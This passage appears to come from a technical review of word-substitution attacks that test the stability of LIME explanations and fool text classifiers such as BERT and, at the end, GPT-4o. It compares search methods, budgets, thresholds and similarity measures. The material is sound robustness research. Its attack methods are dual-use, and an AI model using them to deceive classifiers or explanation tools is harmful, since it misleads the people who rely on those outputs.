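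4. It goes down the list and tries substitutes that have the same part of speech and a similar enough word vector. For each one it runs LIME again. It accepts a substitute only if the label stays the same, the other constraints hold, and the rank-biased overlap with the original explanation falls below the lowest value so far.
5. It stops when it has used up its budget or reached the end of the list.

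The experiments also required at least one protected word to fall in rank, so that the search would not use its budget on changes further down the list. Unlike some searches, XAIFooler does not revisit words it has already replaced.

In the example review, suppose $k$ is 1 and LIME ranks "wastes" first. The search protects "wastes", sets aside "This", and visits "slow", "actors", "fine" and "film" in that order. "Fine" now comes before "film" because words are ordered by the size of the change regardless of its direction, and the change is 0.06 for "fine" and 0.05 for "film".

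The paper's description of the sort order can confuse readers. Burger and colleagues call the sort descending, but they also say that the search gives priority to words of lower predictive importance, and their introduction refers to changes in the least important words. Taken literally, the last phrase would mean starting with "film". The descriptions agree if "lower" means lower than the protected words, so that the search excludes the most important words and then starts with the most influential of the rest. This is also the natural reading of "greedy order", their name for the step. Anyone who reproduces the method should still check the sort direction in the published code.

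Protecting words leaves fewer that can be replaced, which matters most in short texts. If an 11-word text has five stop words and two protected words, the search can replace only the other four. It may then have to accept poor substitutes or fail, as it may when the top words have no candidates.

### What the order gains and costs

Burger and colleagues tested the two parts of XAIFooler by replacing them with random choices. The table gives averages over three kinds of text and three target models. Rank change is the total number of places the original top words moved.

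| Order of words | Choice of substitute | Rank change | Sentence similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 3.51 | 0.85 | 259 |
| Random | Greedy | 4.63 | 0.91 | 123 |
| Importance | Greedy | 6.11 | 0.89 | 157 |

Replacing words in order of importance increases the rank change by 1.48 places (32%), but it also lowers sentence similarity by 0.02 and raises perplexity by 34 points (27%). Choosing the substitute greedily is a better trade-off. It increases the rank change by 1.12 places and also improves the text, halving perplexity and raising similarity by 0.06.

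These percentages understate both the gain and the cost, because neither measure starts at zero. Averaged over the same experiments, LIME's top words move 2.67 places when nobody edits the text, and the original texts have a perplexity of 72. Subtracting these baselines leaves the effect of the edits:

| Order of words, with greedy choice | Extra rank change | Extra perplexity | Places gained per 100 points of perplexity |
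|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.96 | 52 | 3.8 |
| Importance | 3.44 | 85 | 4.0 |

Compared with a random order, replacing words in order of importance increases the extra rank change by about 75% and the extra perplexity by about 65%. It therefore changes explanations more, but hardly more per unit of added perplexity. The importance order does better relative to the loss in sentence similarity, which falls from a perfect score by 0.11, compared with 0.09 for a random order.

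The perplexity comparison is also weak because the short gender-bias texts have such high values that they contribute about three quarters of XAIFooler's average. A larger problem is that the ablation does not report coverage. Replacing influential words probably changes the explanation more often, so the search may accept more replacements when it follows the importance order. That alone could raise both rank change and perplexity. To check this, a tester would have to compare the two orders at the same number of replacements. Burger and colleagues also did not run the search when it was allowed to replace its protected words, which would have shown how much of the rank change in earlier tests came from replacing top words.

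### Rankings from LIME

Leave-one-out scores require probabilities, but some models return only a label. With labels alone, five of the six words in the example review would tie at zero, because only deleting "wastes" would flip the label.

LimeAttack avoids this by masking several words at a time. It makes as many altered copies as the text has words, gets the target model's label for each, and fits LIME's linear model to those labels. A word gets a large weight if the label tends to flip when that word is missing, even if deleting it alone would not flip the label. More elaborate methods add little under a tight query limit, where replacing LIME with SHAP or a decision tree changed the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

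When probabilities are available, simple deletion does slightly better. Zhu and colleagues compared the two rankings in an attack on short film reviews:

| Target model | Coverage with deletion ranking | Coverage with LIME ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| BERT | 16.3% | 17.4% |

The two rankings were almost equally successful. An explanation test has already run LIME on the original text, so ordering the unprotected words by their LIME weights would avoid the extra runs that a deletion ranking needs. If these results carry over, it would also mean about one more replacement in every hundred words.

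### Rankings from a smaller model

Another way to save queries is to compute the ranking on a different model. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, trained small Polish classifiers, ranked words by their influence on the classifiers, and then gave the altered texts to larger language models. Most of their edit types were typing errors, but one replaced words with synonyms or more loosely related words, such as broader terms, from the Polish counterpart of WordNet.

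Their results for PolBERT, one of the small classifiers, illustrate how much order affects coverage. With a SHAP ranking, five related-word replacements changed a correct prediction in 4.9% of cases. A ranking by plain gradients, which they found about as good as picking words at random, needed nine replacements to reach 4.8%. The better order thus nearly halved the number of edits, although both success rates were low.

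To test larger models, Chrabąszcz and colleagues took the SHAP ranking from a Polish version of RoBERTa. Mistral 7B changed its correct answers after related-word replacements in 1.6% to 10.3% of cases, depending on the dataset. Bielik, a Polish language model, did so in 14.5% to 30.7%. But on one task with two possible answers, Bielik was right on only 54% of the original texts, so some of its changes may reflect guessing.

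Ranking words with a smaller model lets every larger model be tested on the same altered texts, at the same coverage. But a larger model may rely on other words, and the test would then miss those while still replacing words that matter to readers. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that editing important words can make key parts of a text unintelligible to people.

### Rankings from word frequency and past attacks

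Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, prepare their ranking before they see the text under attack. They take the 200 most frequent words in a collection of film reviews, leaving out stop words and names, and run many attacks on reviews that contain them. Word frequency only decides which words enter this preparation. The order of replacement comes from a score for each pair of an original word $w$ and a substitute $w'$:

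$$\text{score}(w\to w')=C+L+F-S$$

$C$ is the fall in the model's confidence, $L$ is an adapted LIME weight, and $F$ is the share of past uses in which the substitution helped flip a label. $S$ is meant to penalise a loss of meaning, but as printed it is the similarity to the original with the substitution minus the similarity without it. A substitution that loses meaning makes this difference negative, so subtracting it would raise the score. The sign is presumably a misprint, but a tester who cares about readability should check it before using the formula.

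Scoring word-substitute pairs instead of words alone avoids putting an influential word first when it has no effective substitute. On film reviews with BERT, the method succeeded on 99.7% of texts with an average coverage of 5.35% and 27 queries, while TextFooler succeeded on 99.0% with a coverage of 14.06% and 107 queries. The method's lower coverage comes partly from the order and partly from undoing replacements that turn out to be unnecessary.

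The altered texts often read awkwardly despite low coverage. Enhos and colleagues asked five English teachers to judge 100 of them. On average, the teachers assigned 95.6 texts to the original sentiment, but they rated similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and often called the texts "clunky" or "unnatural". Some substitutions that reliably flip labels are poor synonyms, such as "brainy" for "brilliant" in a film review. The attack also divides a review into short segments and starts with those that contain high-scoring words, so replacements can cluster in a few sentences, where coverage is much higher than in the review as a whole.

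## Setting the budget and the stopping rule

Tests of explanations limit the search for substitutions with a budget and a success threshold. Both limits reduce how much the text changes, because a search that reaches the threshold can stop before using up its budget.

XAIFooler, the 2023 search, had only a budget. Burger and Walter describe the version with both limits. If $r$ is the number of replacements so far, $B$ the budget and $\tau$ the threshold, the search goes on while it has words left to try and

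$$r < B \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}_e(e,e') > \tau$$

The attempt succeeds if the similarity reaches $\tau$ and fails if the search runs out of budget or words first. The budget and the threshold $\tau$ have to suit each other, because almost every explanation will pass as stable if both are low, and almost none will if both are high.

### What a 10% budget allows

The 2023 paper by Burger and colleagues gives one budget in its main text and another in its appendix. For texts of average length in their three collections, the two rules allow:

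| Text | Words | 10%, at least three | 20%, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 11 | 3 (27%) | 3 (27%) |
| Symptom description | 29 | 3 (10%) | 6 (21%) |
| Film review | 230 | 23 (10%) | 46 (20%) |

The minimum of three raises the budget of every text with fewer than 30 words. It lets the search replace three words in an average tweet instead of one, so coverage can reach 27%, well above the roughly 20% at which the same paper reports a loss of consistency. The later experiments clearly allowed more than 10%, since the headaches text had seven replacements in 48 words.

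Because a percentage lets more errors into long texts, a tester also needs a limit on the count. If $a$ is the chance that one substitution is acceptable, and at least a share $q$ of the texts should contain no bad one, then

$$r \le \frac{\ln q}{\ln a}$$

For at least half the texts to be clean, the search can make at most six replacements per text if $a$ is 0.9, four if it is 0.85 and two if it is 0.71. The 10% rule allows 23 in a film review, which is far more than any of these limits. A sensible budget is therefore the smaller of a fixed count, which limits the errors in long texts, and a fixed share of the words, which limits the coverage of short ones.

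### The coverage that a threshold implies

A threshold on the Jaccard index commits the tester to a certain amount of replacement. Even with a perfect explanation method, replacing $m$ of the $n$ listed words with words that are new to the text lowers the index to

$$J=\frac{n-m}{n+m}$$

Setting $J$ equal to the threshold and solving for the replaced share gives

$$\frac{m}{n}=\frac{1-\tau}{1+\tau}$$

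The table compares this share with the average coverage of the successful attempts in the 2024 experiments by Burger and colleagues.

| Threshold | Share of listed words to replace | Coverage, symptom descriptions | Coverage, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 13% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 22% |
| 40% | 43% | 20% | 23% |
| 30% | 54% | 23% | 25% |

The searches needed about half the coverage that the formula implies, or a little more. Burger and colleagues point out that current methods can't reliably keep the context when replacing even a third of the words. They attribute the index's sensitivity to LIME's "natural variation", the differences between its explanations of the same text.

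Part of the gap probably has a simpler cause, which is that coverage is a share of all the words in the text, while the formula uses only the words listed in the explanation. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) gives an example in which a patient reports feeling really sick, describes a rash that covers the whole body, and is worried about the cause. The search changed "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". These three replacements cover 14% of the text's 21 words, but 43% of the seven words listed in each explanation. The Jaccard index is $4/10$, or 40%, exactly as the formula predicts.

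Random variation contributed nothing to that 40%, since the other four words appear in both lists. It can affect the Jaccard index only when the list is shorter than the text, because words near the cut-off can then drop out in one run and return in the next. If LIME listed every word, two runs on the same text would differ only in word order, which does not affect the index. A Jaccard threshold therefore means little unless the tester also gives the length of the list.

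### LIME's variation on unchanged text

When Burger and colleagues varied only the number of shortened copies that LIME draws, the explanations of unedited texts changed by amounts that matter for the choice of threshold:

| Texts | Mean similarity | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 82.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Symptom descriptions | 84.0% | 84.4% | 72.9% |
| Film reviews | 71.5% | 70.4% | 67.3% |

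At a threshold of 70%, up to half of these comparisons on film reviews could count as changed explanations, even though the text was unedited. The 2024 experiments therefore start at 60%. They stop at 30% because the greedy search could rarely get below that within its budget.

The figures are a rough guide to the noise in a particular test. Burger and colleagues do not name the similarity measure beside them, and other measures may react much more strongly to the same noise. Changing the number of copies also adds a difference that a real test would not have. A better baseline repeats LIME with the same settings and new random deletions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on images, does this and averages the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. With $R$ runs and any similarity measure, the same average is

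$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\mathrm{Sim}_e(e_a,e_b)$$

A noise baseline can change a study's conclusion. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a classifier on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. He then used two methods to round ages into three, five or ten groups, and measured how far the weight of age moved in the explanations of 120 predictions. LIME's weight moved in all six conditions, but only two conditions typically moved it more than it moved between two runs on the original data. The data are tables, so the result does not carry over in detail to word substitution.

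Patel cautions that the explanations before and after rounding used the same random draws, while the noise baseline compared different draws. Sharing the draws removes some of the noise, so a change below the baseline may still be real, even though someone comparing two ordinary runs of LIME would not notice it.

A substitution search has the opposite problem, because it looks at many noisy similarities and keeps the lowest. Suppose that 5% of comparisons between unedited texts fall below the threshold. If the search tries $K$ harmless candidates, each with its own random deletions, the chance that at least one seems to succeed is

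$$1-0.95^K$$

LIME deletes words at random, so its explanation can change between runs on the same text. If each candidate substitution has an independent 5% chance of reaching the threshold through this variation alone, the chance that at least one does is 40% for 10 candidates, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates for a single word. Reusing the same deletions in every run reduces the risk, but the result may then depend on those deletions. An attempt that reaches the threshold should therefore count as a success only if the explanation still differs when the tester runs LIME again.

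### One threshold, several measures

A 60% threshold is also a very different test depending on the measure. Besides the Jaccard index and rank-biased overlap, Burger and colleagues tried two measures that compare the positions of words.

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. A word missing from the new list adds half the length of the list. In the rash example above, the four remaining words moved five places in total, and the three missing ones add 3.5 each, which makes 15.5. The largest possible total without missing words is 24, so the similarity is $1-15.5/24$, or 35%. About two thirds of the measured difference comes from the replacements.

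Kendall's tau normally counts the pairs of words that have changed order. Burger and colleagues print a formula that instead counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. In the rash example, "rash" and "body" swapped places and all seven positions differ, so the printed formula gives a similarity of 0. But only one of the six pairs formed by the four remaining words changed order. Under the printed formula, moving a single word from the bottom of a list to the top shifts all the others and reduces the similarity to 0. The results labelled "Kendall" are therefore not evidence about the usual measure.

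These are the shares of symptom descriptions on which the greedy search succeeded. "Weighted" means that changes to words with large LIME weights count for more.

| Measure | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall, as printed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jaccard | 100% | 98% | 52% | 6% |
| Spearman's footrule | 100% | 92% | 58% | 18% |
| Spearman's footrule, weighted | 94% | 60% | 28% | 4% |
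| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.7$ | 30% | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | 28% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 24% | 24% | 18% | 6% |
| Jaccard, weighted | 14% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

At 60%, LIME looks either very unstable or fairly stable, depending on the measure. Burger and colleagues reject Kendall because LIME's own instability is enough to produce the successes recorded with that measure. The weighted Jaccard index has the opposite problem. It rarely registers a change, because a search that has to leave the top words in the text can hardly affect most of the weight. In the headaches text, "headaches" alone carries more than two thirds of the combined weight of the top six words. Each batch had only 50 texts, so small differences in the table mean little. A success rate of 24% is 12 texts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 37%.

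Rank-biased overlap with $p=0.5$ has the same success rate at 60% and 50%, and this follows from its definition. If a new word takes first place, the lists have nothing in common at depth 1, and the similarity is at most

$$1-(1-p)=p=50\%$$

If the first word keeps its place, the lists share at least one word at every depth, and the similarity is at least

$$(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^{\,k-1}}{k}=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-p}\approx 69\%$$

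No value between 50% and 69% is possible, so thresholds of 50% and 60% both test whether the explanation has a new top word. On tweets too, the rate is 40% at both thresholds. The gap makes the setting easy to interpret, but changes lower down are ignored unless the threshold is above 69%, where noise becomes a problem. With $p=0.7$, the value can be as high as 70% when the top word changes and as low as 52% when it stays, so a result of 60% can mean either a new top word or the same top word with many changes below it.

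### Credit for synonyms

Jaccard and the footrule treat "alarmed" as a complete stranger to "worried". In 2025 Burger and colleagues corrected this with synonymity weighting, which gives partial credit when the new list contains the substitute for a word in the old one. The credit $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and they took it from the cosine between the two words' vectors in GloVe, an embedding trained on tweets. The Jaccard index becomes

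$$J_W=\frac{(n-m)+\sum s}{n+m}$$

In the rash example, this raises the similarity from 40% to 64%, which implies an average credit of about 0.8 for the three pairs.

The success rates at the 60% threshold fell as follows:

| Measure | Symptom descriptions | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 100% → 18% | 100% → 5% |
| Spearman's footrule | 100% → 0% | 100% → 5% |
| Kendall, as printed | 100% → 100% | 100% → 88% |
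| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | 28% → 10% | 28% → 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.7$ | 30% → 26% | 40% → 33% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 24% → 24% | 40% → 40% |

Most of the instability measured by Jaccard and the footrule therefore came from replacing words with their synonyms. These replacements have little effect on rank-biased overlap with $p=0.5$ if the top word stays in the text, so giving credit for synonyms changes that score little.

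Another of Burger's examples shows that the credit can hide a drop in rank. A patient's "I have a lot of heartburn" became "I got a batch of indigestion". "Heartburn" had been first in the explanation and "indigestion" came fifth, so the search evidently did not protect the top word. With credit, the Jaccard index rose from 50% to 62% and the footrule from 39% to 61%, so at a 60% threshold both would now count the explanation as unchanged. Rank-biased overlap with $p=0.5$ rose only from 16% to 17%. A doctor would probably prefer rank-biased overlap here, since the patient's main complaint fell four places.

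Burger and colleagues calculated the corrected rates by applying the credit only to the finished texts. Repeating the searches with it would have taken more than another month of computing. A search guided by the corrected measure might choose other words and succeed more often, so 18% is best read as a lower limit on the instability such a search could find in LIME.

The formulas also have flaws that a tester should fix before using them:

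- The denominator of $J_W$ still counts a word and its synonym separately. Three perfect synonyms in a list of seven would score 70%, not 100%. Burger suggests subtracting the number of matched pairs from the denominator, which would raise the rash example from 64% to 91%.
- The weighted footrule divides the distance a word moves by the credit. A substitute that keeps the rank of the old word adds no distance, however poor a synonym it is. This may be one reason why every success on symptom descriptions disappeared.
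- In the rash example, the printed value for weighted rank-biased overlap with $p=0.5$ is 88%. The top words of the two lists differ and neither is a substitute for the other, so the value cannot exceed 50%. The program may have given credit to "rash" and "body" for swapping places.

The source of the credit also matters. Burger repeated the calculation with fastText, another embedding, and with WordNet, where a pair of words gets full credit or none. Averaged over the four thresholds, Jaccard's success rate on symptom descriptions fell from 64% to 8% with GloVe, 7% with fastText and 28% with WordNet. On tweets it fell from 54% to 1%, 2% and 34%. With Jaccard, then, LIME looks almost perfectly stable on tweets under either embedding but unstable on about a third of them under WordNet, although Burger concludes that the choice is not particularly important. GloVe is probably too generous,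 because ordinary embeddings give some credit to antonyms and unrelated words, and WordNet is probably too strict, because it omits many near-synonyms.

### Choosing both values

A tester can base the threshold on LIME's noise and the budget on the quality of the substitutions, then check that the two are compatible. The steps below use a small set of pilot texts excluded from the main test.

1. Fix the similarity measure, the length of the explanation and the number of copies LIME draws. More copies reduce the noise, up to a point. In 2023 Burger and colleagues settled on 1,500 for tweets, 2,500 for symptom descriptions and 4,500 for film reviews.
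2. Run LIME ten times on each unedited pilot text, with new random deletions each time, and compute the similarity of all 45 pairs of explanations. Five runs may be too few. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that the number of runs made little difference to estimates for LIME and two other methods, but on one dataset five runs exaggerated the distances between features.
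3. Set the threshold below the similarity that 95% of these pairs exceed. This matches the cut-off of Patel, who calls a change large if it is greater than 95% of the changes between repeated runs.
4. Ask people to judge single substitutions from the pilot texts. Use the share they accept as $a$ in the formula for the budget, and allow no more than 20% of the words in any text. If they accept 85% and half the texts should be clean, the budget for a 29-word description is four words.
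5. Work out how a perfect explanation method would score. Take an original explanation, replace as many unprotected words as the budget allows with synonyms at the same ranks, and compute the similarity. With a list of seven words and four replacements, the plain Jaccard index is $3/11$, or 27%, so even a perfect method would fail at all four thresholds. Rank-biased overlap with $p=0.5$ stays above 69% as long as the top word is protected. If the perfect method fails, change the measure or give credit for synonyms. A higher budget would only make the problem worse.
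6. Whenever the search reaches the threshold, run LIME ten more times on both the original and the altered text, and count a success only if the median similarity between the two sets of explanations is still below the threshold. These 20 runs cost less than trying 50 candidates for one word.

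## Finding the fewest replacements

A search that stays within its budget may still replace more words than necessary. In the tennis text, which Burger and Walter also print, replacing "play" with "toy" was enough to get below the 30% threshold, but the longer version has three more replacements.

### Why greedy search replaces too many words

A greedy search accepts any substitution that brings it closer to its goal, even slightly, and never undoes one. An early replacement therefore stays in the text even if later ones make it unnecessary. The search can also miss two substitutions that have a large effect only together.

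As an invented example, suppose a text allows three substitutions, A, B and C, in that order from left to right, and the success threshold is 60%.

| Substitutions made | Similarity of the explanations |
|---|---|
| A | 80% |
| B | 85% |
| C | 88% |
| A and B | 72% |
| A and C | 75% |
| B and C | 55% |
| A, B and C | 50% |

The greedy search starts with A, which has the largest effect on its own. It adds B and then C, stopping with three replacements even though B and C alone would have been enough.

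The only sure way to find the minimum is to try every single substitution, then every pair, and so on. If $n$ words can be replaced and each has $m$ acceptable candidates, the number of texts with exactly $r$ replacements is

$$\binom{n}{r}\,m^r$$

A text with 15 replaceable words and ten candidates for each has 150 variants with one replacement, 10,500 with two and 455,000 with three. An explanation test needs a complete run of LIME for each variant. A tester can therefore try every variant with one replacement to find out whether one is enough, but beyond that has to use a search that skips most combinations.

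### Keeping alternatives and restoring words

Beam search keeps the best $b$ altered texts after each round and extends all of them. With $b=2$, it would keep A and B after the first round of the example, find the pair B and C in the second, and stop. Greedy search is the special case $b=1$.

Genetic search works on a population of altered texts. In each generation it favours the texts with the best scores, combines pairs of them (crossover) and makes another replacement in each result (mutation). Crossover can remove replacements as well as add them. If one text contains replacement B and another contains replacement C, cutting both texts between those two words and swapping the ends produces one text with both replacements and one with neither.

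In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic search with a population of 60 and up to 20 generations. On long film reviews, the search changed an LSTM classifier's label in 97% of cases, with an average coverage of 14.7%. Their greedy baseline succeeded in 52% of cases, with a coverage of 19%. The baseline picked words at random, so the comparison probably exaggerates the genetic search's advantage over a greedy search that ranks words by importance.

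A restoring search works backwards from a heavily altered text. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, designed one for target models that return only a label:

1. Replace random words with random synonyms until the label changes, up to 30% of the text.
2. Restore each replaced word on its own. Discard the restorations that bring back the original label, and rank the others by how similar they make the text to the original.
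3. Restore words in that order, stopping before the original label would return.
4. Refine the result with a genetic search that favours similarity to the original. At each position it tries the original word first, then other synonyms.

In the invented example, a restoring search that started with all three substitutions could take back A and still be below the threshold.

A tester can also add a restoring pass to the end of a greedy search. The program tries restoring each of the $r$ replaced words, keeps the restoration that leaves the most natural text among those still below the threshold, and repeats until none qualifies. This takes at most

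$$r+(r-1)+\dots+1=\frac{r(r+1)}{2}$$

runs of LIME, or 28 for a text with seven replacements. The result may not be the true minimum, but every replacement left in it is needed as long as the others stay.

### Search methods on the same texts

Researchers often introduce a new search together with new filters, which makes it hard to tell which one improved the results. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) kept the candidates and filters fixed and changed only the search. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on three datasets.

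Their comparison includes two kinds of greedy search. A ranked search, like TextFooler's, decides the order of the words at the start and then replaces them one by one. A full greedy search tries replacing every remaining word in each round and keeps the best substitution. The computation required grows in proportion to the length of the text for a ranked search, and with the square of the length for a full greedy search. Beam search multiplies the computation of a full greedy search by the beam width $b$.

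These are the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with candidates from WordNet:

| Search | Success | Queries | Coverage | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% | 125% |
| Ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% | 99% |
| PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% | 66% |
| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% | 50% |
| Beam, $b=8$ | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% | 46% |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% | 77% |
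| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% | 111% |

PWWS is a ranked search that multiplies each word's importance by the largest effect of any of its substitutes. Particle swarm search works on a population, like genetic search, but combines each text with the best versions found so far. Coverage and perplexity are averages over the texts that every search solved, so those two columns use the same texts for each search.

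Switching from a deletion ranking to a full greedy search halved coverage, while keeping eight alternatives lowered it by only another 0.3 percentage points. On short film reviews, coverage was 14.6% with the deletion ranking, 10.3% with the full greedy search and 10.1% with eight alternatives. Like the deletion ranking, the full greedy search never undoes a replacement, so most of the unnecessary replacements in these experiments came from trying words in a fixed order.

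Particle swarm search succeeded most often but replaced twice as many words as beam search, so a high success rate does not necessarily mean few replacements.

The searches in the table had no query limit, so the table does not compare them at equal numbers of queries. Yoo and colleagues also measured success under query limits of up to 20,000 for Yelp reviews and 3,000 for shorter texts. On both kinds of review, ranked searches did best with few queries, full greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose, and the two population searches lagged behind. On sentence pairs, ranking the words did not improve success enough to justify the queries it used. For these limits, the published results cover success but not coverage.

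They recommend beam search for short texts and a ranked search for texts longer than a few sentences. They doubt the value of PWWS because it needs more queries than a deletion ranking and succeeds less often than a full greedy search. But for a tester who cares about readability, it looks like a good compromise on long texts. On Yelp, its coverage was a third lower than the deletion ranking's, and it used about a quarter of the queries of a full greedy search.

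### Genetic search on explanations

Burger and Walter wanted to find the smallest number of replacements that changes a LIME explanation by a given amount. They compared the ranked greedy search from 2023 with a genetic search modelled on that of Alzantot and colleagues, but with a population of only 10 and at most 10 generations. Even so, the genetic search took about three and a half times as long per text. They ran every combination of nine similarity measures and four thresholds on twenty of the tweets and twenty of the symptom descriptions.

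In each generation, the program discards the worse half of the population, cuts pairs of the remaining texts at a random point, swaps their ends and mutates the results. The score rewards low similarity between explanations. It limits the number of replacements but does not reward using fewer, so the count stays low only because the search stops when it reaches the threshold.

Some of the results for symptom descriptions are below, with the genetic search first in each cell:

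| Measure and threshold | Success | Average coverage | Fewest replacements in any text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-biased overlap ($p=0.5$), 30% | 45% / 9% | 11% / 11% | 1 / 2 |
| Rank-biased overlap ($p=0.5$), 50% | 50% / 22% | 8% / 4% | 1 / 1 |
| Spearman's footrule, weighted, 30% | 35% / 4% | 14% / 15% | 3 / 7 |
| Spearman's footrule, weighted, 60% | 85% / 87% | 11% / 11% | 1 / 1 |
| Jaccard, weighted, 50% | 30% / 4% | 17% / 21% | 3 / 6 |
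| Jaccard, 40% | 50% / 65% | 20% / 20% | 3 / 4 |

The genetic search succeeded far more often where the greedy search had mostly failed. With the plain Jaccard index, which almost any replacement lowers, the greedy search did at least as well as the genetic search. Results on tweets were similarly split at the 30% threshold. With the weighted footrule, the genetic search succeeded on 24% of tweets and the greedy search on none. The greedy search did better with the plain version, succeeding on 20% compared with 12% for the genetic search.

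The samples are small. The printed percentages fit 20 symptom descriptions for the genetic search and 23 for the greedy one, so 45% against 9% probably means nine texts against two. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time, but it is one of 36 comparisons on these texts. The difference between three and seven replacements is weaker evidence. The greedy search's seven comes from a single success, apparently the headaches text. The genetic search's three is the lowest count among about seven successes, and the lowest of seven counts is likely to be smaller than a single count. On the headaches text, the genetic search needed four replacements.

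The extra running time could also explain part of the gain. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments on short film reviews, a full greedy search took 69 queries, while a search using the deletion ranking took 40. About half of those 40 were for the ranking itself, which does not require LIME. A full greedy search might therefore take about as long as this genetic search on short texts, but nobody has compared the two on explanations. A longer search also runs LIME more often, which gives random variation more chances to push the similarity below the threshold. Burger and Walter do not describe repeating LIME on the final texts, so some successes of either search may be due to chance.

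### Averages that leave out the failures

Average coverage hardly differs between the two searches, except in one row of the table, where the genetic search's average is twice as high. As with the strict and loose filters, each average includes only the texts on which that search succeeded, so the averages are not comparable.

Suppose both searches solve the same five easy texts with 4% coverage, and the genetic search also solves five harder texts with 12% coverage. The genetic search's average coverage is then 8%, twice that of the greedy search, even though it did equally well on the easy texts and better on the hard ones.

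One remedy is to average only over texts that every search solved, as Yoo and colleagues did. Another is to count, for each number of replacements $r$,

$$S(r)=\frac{\text{texts solved with at most } r \text{ replacements}}{\text{all texts attempted}}$$

Failures stay in the denominator, so a search can't look better by failing on difficult texts. Both remedies require results for individual texts, which the tables published by Burger and Walter do not include.

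### Few replacements, good and bad

Two searches can need the same number of replacements but produce texts of very different quality. One patient's 39-word description begins "I've been feeling really sick" and later includes "I'm sweating a lot". The genetic search changed "really" to "truly", which readers would be unlikely to notice. The greedy search changed "lot" to "batches", producing "sweating a batches". The similarities of the explanations were 49.1% and 49.0%, so the worse text had almost no advantage.

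The greedy search made the better substitution on one tweet. It changed "good job" to "nice job", while the genetic search changed "you hit the two top words" to "you strike the two top words". Neither search scores how natural a substitution is, so which one produces the better text is largely luck. It would be better to collect all single substitutions that reach the threshold and let a person or a stricter filter choose among them.

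"Really" and "lot" both occur twice in the patient's description, and each search replaced only one of the two occurrences. LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one feature, so replacing only one occurrence splits the feature in two. Even a perfect synonym might therefore change a correct explanation. A tester can avoid this by replacing only words that occur once.

In the headaches text, the genetic search made four replacements, a coverage of 8.3%, compared with 14.6% for the greedy search. The explanations' similarity was 29.1%, just below the threshold. But the patient now says "I ai been adopting headaches", describes pain on the "left hand of my head" and reports "also getting nausea". The sentence about pain relievers, which the greedy search had wrecked, is intact, but the other three contain errors.

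Both searches replaced "having" and "side" and turned one "have" into "ai". The greedy search made four more replacements, all in the sentence about pain relievers. A restoring pass might have undone some of those four, but the text would still have been poor.

### Query limits and starting points

The effect of a query limit depends on where a search starts. A search that starts from the original text fails if it runs out of queries, while one that starts from a heavily altered text still has a result, but with many words left to restore.

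Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, tested several searches under tight query limits. Their search, LBA, starts from a randomly altered text and uses only the target model's label. It repeatedly picks one of the replaced words at random and tries another synonym, and it can return to the same word later. LBA uses a score to decide whether each new text is promising enough to query the model. The score combines the text's quality with how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far. When a new text flips the label, LBA also tries to restore original words.

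These are the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, which average 152 words:

| Search | Query limit | Success | Coverage | Sentence similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 200 | 32.2% | 7.7% | 0.935 | 102 |
| TextFooler | 600 | 80.1% | 8.3% | 0.938 | 98 |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 200 | 97.1% | 34.2% | 0.692 | 439 |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 600 | 99.6% | 20.2% | 0.802 | 211 |
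| LBA | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 0.926 | 105 |
| LBA | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 0.942 | 97 |

TextFooler starts from the original text, so a higher query limit mainly raised its success rate. Its coverage rose slightly, probably because the additional successes were harder texts. The other two searches share the same random start, so their success rates are the same, and more queries let them restore more of the original words. For the search of Maheshwary and colleagues, tripling the limit cut coverage from a third of the text to a fifth and halved perplexity. LBA gained much less because its texts were already close to the original at 200 queries. Its coverage fell from 14.0% at 50 queries to 12.1% at 150 on short film reviews, and from 4.2% at 400 to 3.7% at 1,000 on long ones.

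Attacks on newer models needed more changes. When LBA attacked GPT-4o with a limit of 200 queries, it succeeded on about half of the Yelp reviews, with average coverage of 22.3% and sentence similarity of 0.77.

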